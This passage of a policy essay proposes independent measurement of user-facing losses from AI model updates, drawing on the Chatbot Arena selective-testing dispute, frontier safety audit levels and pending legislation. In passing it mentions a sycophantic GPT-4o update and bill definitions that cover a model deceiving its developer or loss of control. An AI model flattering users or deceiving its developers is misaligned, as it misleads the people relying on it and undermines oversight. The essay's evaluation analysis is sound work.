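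Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are, but they suggest that if measuring users' losses were voluntary, companies might collect the figures without publishing them. Companies mostly lack a commercial reason to measure carbon emissions. They have one to measure users' losses, because unhappy users may leave, but they have much less reason to publish the results.

### A public vote that developers could influence

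Asking users directly doesn't by itself keep developers from influencing the result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the public voting site now known as Arena, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that a few large developers had privately tested many unreleased versions and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in one month before releasing Llama 4.

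Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 identical versions each receive a score with a typical random error of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. In its reply to the study, Arena pointed out that visitors keep voting after a model's release and that these new votes don't have the same bias. It estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as more votes come in.

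Fresh votes correct for luck, but not for a developer's choice of the version that best suits Arena's visitors. If a version wins because its answers are longer and more cheerful, it will probably keep winning, though it may be no better for someone who needs a letter to the tax office. Willison (2025) quotes the platform's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model it had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The platform then added the publicly available version.

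The two sides also disagreed about who received the site's data, which developers can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it. The 83 models whose parameters anyone can download, but whose developers hadn't released everything else, had together received 29.7 per cent. Arena countered that open models accounted for 40.9 per cent of comparisons. The figures differ mostly because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9 per cent. Including those brings their total for open models to 38.6 per cent.

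The researchers tested whether the data gave developers an advantage by raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena objected that this test has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have risen in the site's own rankings. That is fair, but training on the site's own prompts probably gives some advantage there.

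Several of the study's authors work at Cohere, a developer that had entered its own models on Arena and suspected the site of showing one of them too rarely. Arena replied that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say Cohere first tested models privately for this research.

Arena has since tightened some of its rules. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had disappeared from comparisons, although the site listed only 47 as retired. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site's policy as of April, provides for a public list of all retired models. Scores from before a model's release count as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and a developer that publishes an early score must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. The April policy also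 let developers choose a system prompt for the test, but Arena's newer *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* does not include that option.

But Arena hasn't adopted the researchers' first recommendation, to publish the score of every version a developer submits. Developers may still test several versions anonymously, see the results privately and receive conversation data to help them improve their models. An evaluator who compares updates could avoid this problem by accepting one candidate per update or publishing the results for all of them.

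A further difficulty is that Arena now ranks companies publicly and also sells them help with improving their models. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026), by June 2026 it was earning at a rate of $100 million a year from selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Its chief executive said it competes "for the same dollar" as the data-labelling companies that help developers with post-training. None of this shows that Arena favours its customers, and it publishes its ranking software and part of its data so that others can check the calculations.

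### Safety audits, guidance and legislation

Developers are about to give more outsiders access, but the purpose is to find dangers. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement is part of an accord that Semafor calls nonbinding, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

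*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes how such audits could work and defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What auditors do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on what the company tells them, and reach conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
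| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the findings | Not yet feasible |

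These levels describe how thoroughly an auditor has checked a company's safety and security. A company could do well in an audit at any level while its assistant became cold or repetitive. The proposed scope includes some harms to users, such as errors that damage their property, addiction to AI and help with self-harm. An auditor might therefore investigate a sycophantic update, but probably not one that made everyone's bedtime stories alike.

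Users' losses are easier to audit than safety in one respect, because users can see when an answer is worse, while outsiders can't see whether a company has protected its model from theft. An evaluator with two versions of the assistant and a panel of users can therefore learn a lot without reading the company's internal records.

Brundage and colleagues' rules on independence would work for either purpose. Auditors would choose their own metrics, disclose financial ties and wait a set period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Some contributors work for METR or Apollo Research, which already test models for developers and might gain from more auditing, but the rules would restrict auditors as well as developers.

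OpenAI's advice for outside testers, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), covers three kinds of claim: what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards hold up, and how models compare under equivalent conditions. It doesn't cover losses that users report, but its advice on comparisons is still useful, particularly that evaluators should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and describe the whole set-up. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, giving the model ten times as many tokens improved its performance by up to 59 per cent. If a developer reduced the token budget while updating the model, users might blame the new model for a loss that the smaller budget had caused.

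*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes its members' practices. Outsiders may confirm a developer's results, test its safety claims by different methods, or supply expertise it lacks. The report expressly excludes general performance tests. The Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, which is sensible if the developer isn't the only one deciding what is necessary.

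No major US proposal would fill the gap. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. None of the provisions it describes requires measuring the losses that users report.

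The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, since revised, also defined failure narrowly. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026) defines a "critical safety incident" as theft of a model's parameters or unauthorised access to them, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. An update that made an assistant useless to half its customers wouldn't qualify. But that version would also have required the largest developers, roughly five companies according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, to retain a licensed verifier for ongoing assessment. A verifier with that kind of access could also compare model versions, if a law required it or the developer asked for it.

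The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, doesn't require such a comparison either. Its safety and security chapter covers large-scale risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code lists users' feedback as one way to monitor a released model, but the monitoring is for signs of those risks.

An evaluator of users' losses probably should not have the power to stop a release, which all three American bills would give the government. An evaluator with that power might have blocked the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which many users felt as a loss, and so kept the more sycophantic model in use. Publishing the findings promptly is a milder remedy that lets users and the company respond to the loss without having to accept how the evaluator weighs it.

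### What the evaluator needs from the developer

Ideally, an evaluator would test an update before its release, while the developer can still change it. Developers will object that unreleased models leak, but secrecy can't be an absolute obstacle, since they already let Arena's visitors try unreleased models under anonymous labels. They will also object to the delay, which is a more serious problem. Detecting a 3-point change takes about 1,300 tasks, which a panel of 400 people could judge within days, but asking them what they did with a text takes another week. The developer could receive the panel's judgments before launch and the follow-up answers afterwards. It should also be free to release an urgent fix without waiting, as OpenAI did when it rolled back the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

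The evaluator also has to make sure the panel tested the same model that customers receive, because a developer could otherwise give the panel a more agreeable version. Written confirmation helps, but the evaluator can check by buying an ordinary subscription and rerunning some of the tasks.

The evaluator can't run a blind comparison once the developer has switched off the old version. Keeping that version running for everyone is expensive, but the evaluator needs only a few thousand answers. A developer could store the old version with its system prompt and settings, then run it for a few days when the evaluator needs it. Six months of such access after each update would also let the evaluator test complaints that arrive late. Arena asks developers to keep a launched model available for at least 30 days, which is too short for a trial in which people use each version for several weeks.

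Some old versions are too unsafe to stay in general use. The evaluator could limit such a version to tasks unrelated to the danger, or use answers saved before its retirement. Saved answers are less useful because the evaluator can't ask follow-up questions.

Developers also change their products without telling users, as people who complained about Claude Code in spring 2026 discovered. The evaluator therefore needs a dated log of changes to the model, the system prompt, the default settings and the software that selects what the model sees. A developer may reasonably object that it makes too many changes to announce and that announcing some of them would help attackers. The developer could limit the log to those four kinds of change, share it with the evaluator in confidence, and publish it later without the sensitive entries.

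Even a completely honest developer can't log bugs it doesn't know about. The evaluator should therefore run the same few hundred prompts through the product every day. If the responses shift suddenly and no log entry explains why, the evaluator would have reason to question the developer. This daily test would have been useful during Anthropic's routing problems in 2025.

Whole conversations are the best evidence of what went wrong, but they may contain a user's medical history or the troubles of a friend who never agreed to take part, so a developer can't simply hand them over. Users can donate their own, as the students who tried MonitrLLM did, and the evaluator can remove identifying details and delete the text when the study ends. However, people who donate may differ from those who don't. For rare failures, the developer could run the evaluator's software on its own records and return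 only totals, although the evaluator would then have to trust that the records were complete.

The evaluator must also decide what the developer can see. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older version of the site's rules, allowed a developer that tested an unreleased model to receive samples of up to 20 per cent of the votes. Such data helps developers fix real faults, but it also lets them train on the panel's tasks. The evaluator can prevent this by withholding the tasks until the comparison is over and using new ones next time.

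Evidence from medicine strongly supports recording the outcomes before anyone sees the results. In 2004, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared the protocols of 102 trials approved by Danish ethics committees with the articles that reported them. In 62 per cent of the trials, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome, the result a trial is mainly designed to test. The articles were also more likely to report statistically significant results in full. An AI developer explaining an unpopular update could likewise change which outcomes it counts, or report the favourable ones more fully.

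Registration works only if somebody checks the reported outcomes against it. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered or published plans, and found that 58 had misreported their outcomes. The evaluator's final report should therefore list every registered outcome and explain why any results are missing.

Developers may object that a fixed list of outcomes soon becomes outdated and lets them see exactly what to train for. The evaluator can add outcomes at any time, as long as readers can see which ones were added late. Training for the list can also serve the measure's purpose, for example if a company makes its assistant warmer because warmth is on the list, and users notice the improvement on tasks the company has never seen.

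The evaluator must be free to publish without the developer's approval. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments based on non-public information. Companies have good reason to worry that a report will contain factual errors, trade secrets or instructions for getting round safeguards. The contract could give them two weeks to point out mistakes and ask for the removal of specific secrets, with an arbitrator to settle disputes. The evaluator would then publish the report with the company's reply.

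Such replies can be valuable. Arena pointed out that Singh and colleagues had omitted the margins of error from two scores for the same model, 1069 and 1054. The margins were about 20 points or more each way, so the difference could easily have been due to chance. If publishing the study had required Arena's approval, the public might have seen neither the study nor the correction.

### Four possible hosts

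A university consortium, a users' association, a public body or a contractor paid by the developer could run the measure. These options differ mainly in funding, access and credibility.

| Host | Main advantage | Main weakness | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| University consortium | Knows how to sample people and analyse results, and can usually publish freely | Depends on short grants, and its researchers may want computing power or jobs from developers | Funding for several years, and a public list of ties to developers |
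| Users' association | Can speak for the people who bear the losses | Its members may be unusually dissatisfied or enthusiastic, and it may lack technical staff | A random sample from outside its membership |
| Public body | Has stable funding and could have a legal right to access | Is open to political pressure and may be slow | A fixed budget and the right to publish without a minister's approval |
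| Contractor paid by the developer | Can start quickly and get close technical access | Needs the developer's next contract | Payment through a common fund, with no right for the developer to choose or dismiss the contractor |

The contractor would be the easiest host to set up, and the developer would probably cooperate with it most willingly. But it would also have the clearest stake in pleasing the developer, and trials of psychotherapy suggest that researchers' allegiances can affect results even when the researchers act in good faith. The safeguard in the table would remove much of this problem by preventing the developer from choosing or dismissing the contractor, but it would also make the contractor close to a public body.

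Cost need not rule out the other three. Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a 5-point change in each of five groups of tasks, and the versions disagree on 15 per cent of the tasks. That takes about 2,350 tasks, or 4,700 judgements. At three minutes each and $20 an hour, the judging would cost about $4,700 for each update. Staff, software and recruitment would cost much more, but a research grant should still cover the total.

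Public bodies have some relevant experience. The French government runs the blind comparison site compar:IA, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tested OpenAI's models. But a government may also be a large customer of the developers, or may want an assistant to treat political subjects in a particular way, so it should not choose the outcomes by itself.

Users' associations have shown more interest in safety than in everyday losses. In September 2026, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports joined other signers in asking the Senate to make independent audits mandatory, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Consumer Reports already tests household products, so it would be well placed to check whether an assistant still does what people bought it for.

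A university project may not stay independent. Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, became a company in 2025 and was soon selling evaluations to the developers it ranked. A consortium could guard against this with a charter that forbids it from selling services to the companies it evaluates and a plan for who takes over the data if it closes.

It would probably be best to divide the work among three organisations. An association could recruit users and lead the choice of outcomes, a consortium could run the comparisons and publish the results, and a public body could fund the comparisons and secure access. The developer would supply the versions and the log, and would keep running its own tests, since it sees rare failures that no panel will encounter. This division would make it harder for any one organisation to distort the results, but the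 three partners may take longer to agree than the weeks between updates allow, so the consortium should make the final decisions on methods and publication.

A consortium could begin without waiting for a law. Some developers sell access to dated versions of their models, so researchers with ordinary paid accounts can run blind comparisons between them. Users can also donate conversations without the company's help. The researchers couldn't test unreleased updates or versions the developer had withdrawn, but they could save answers from every version still on sale and use them for comparison after a version is withdrawn.
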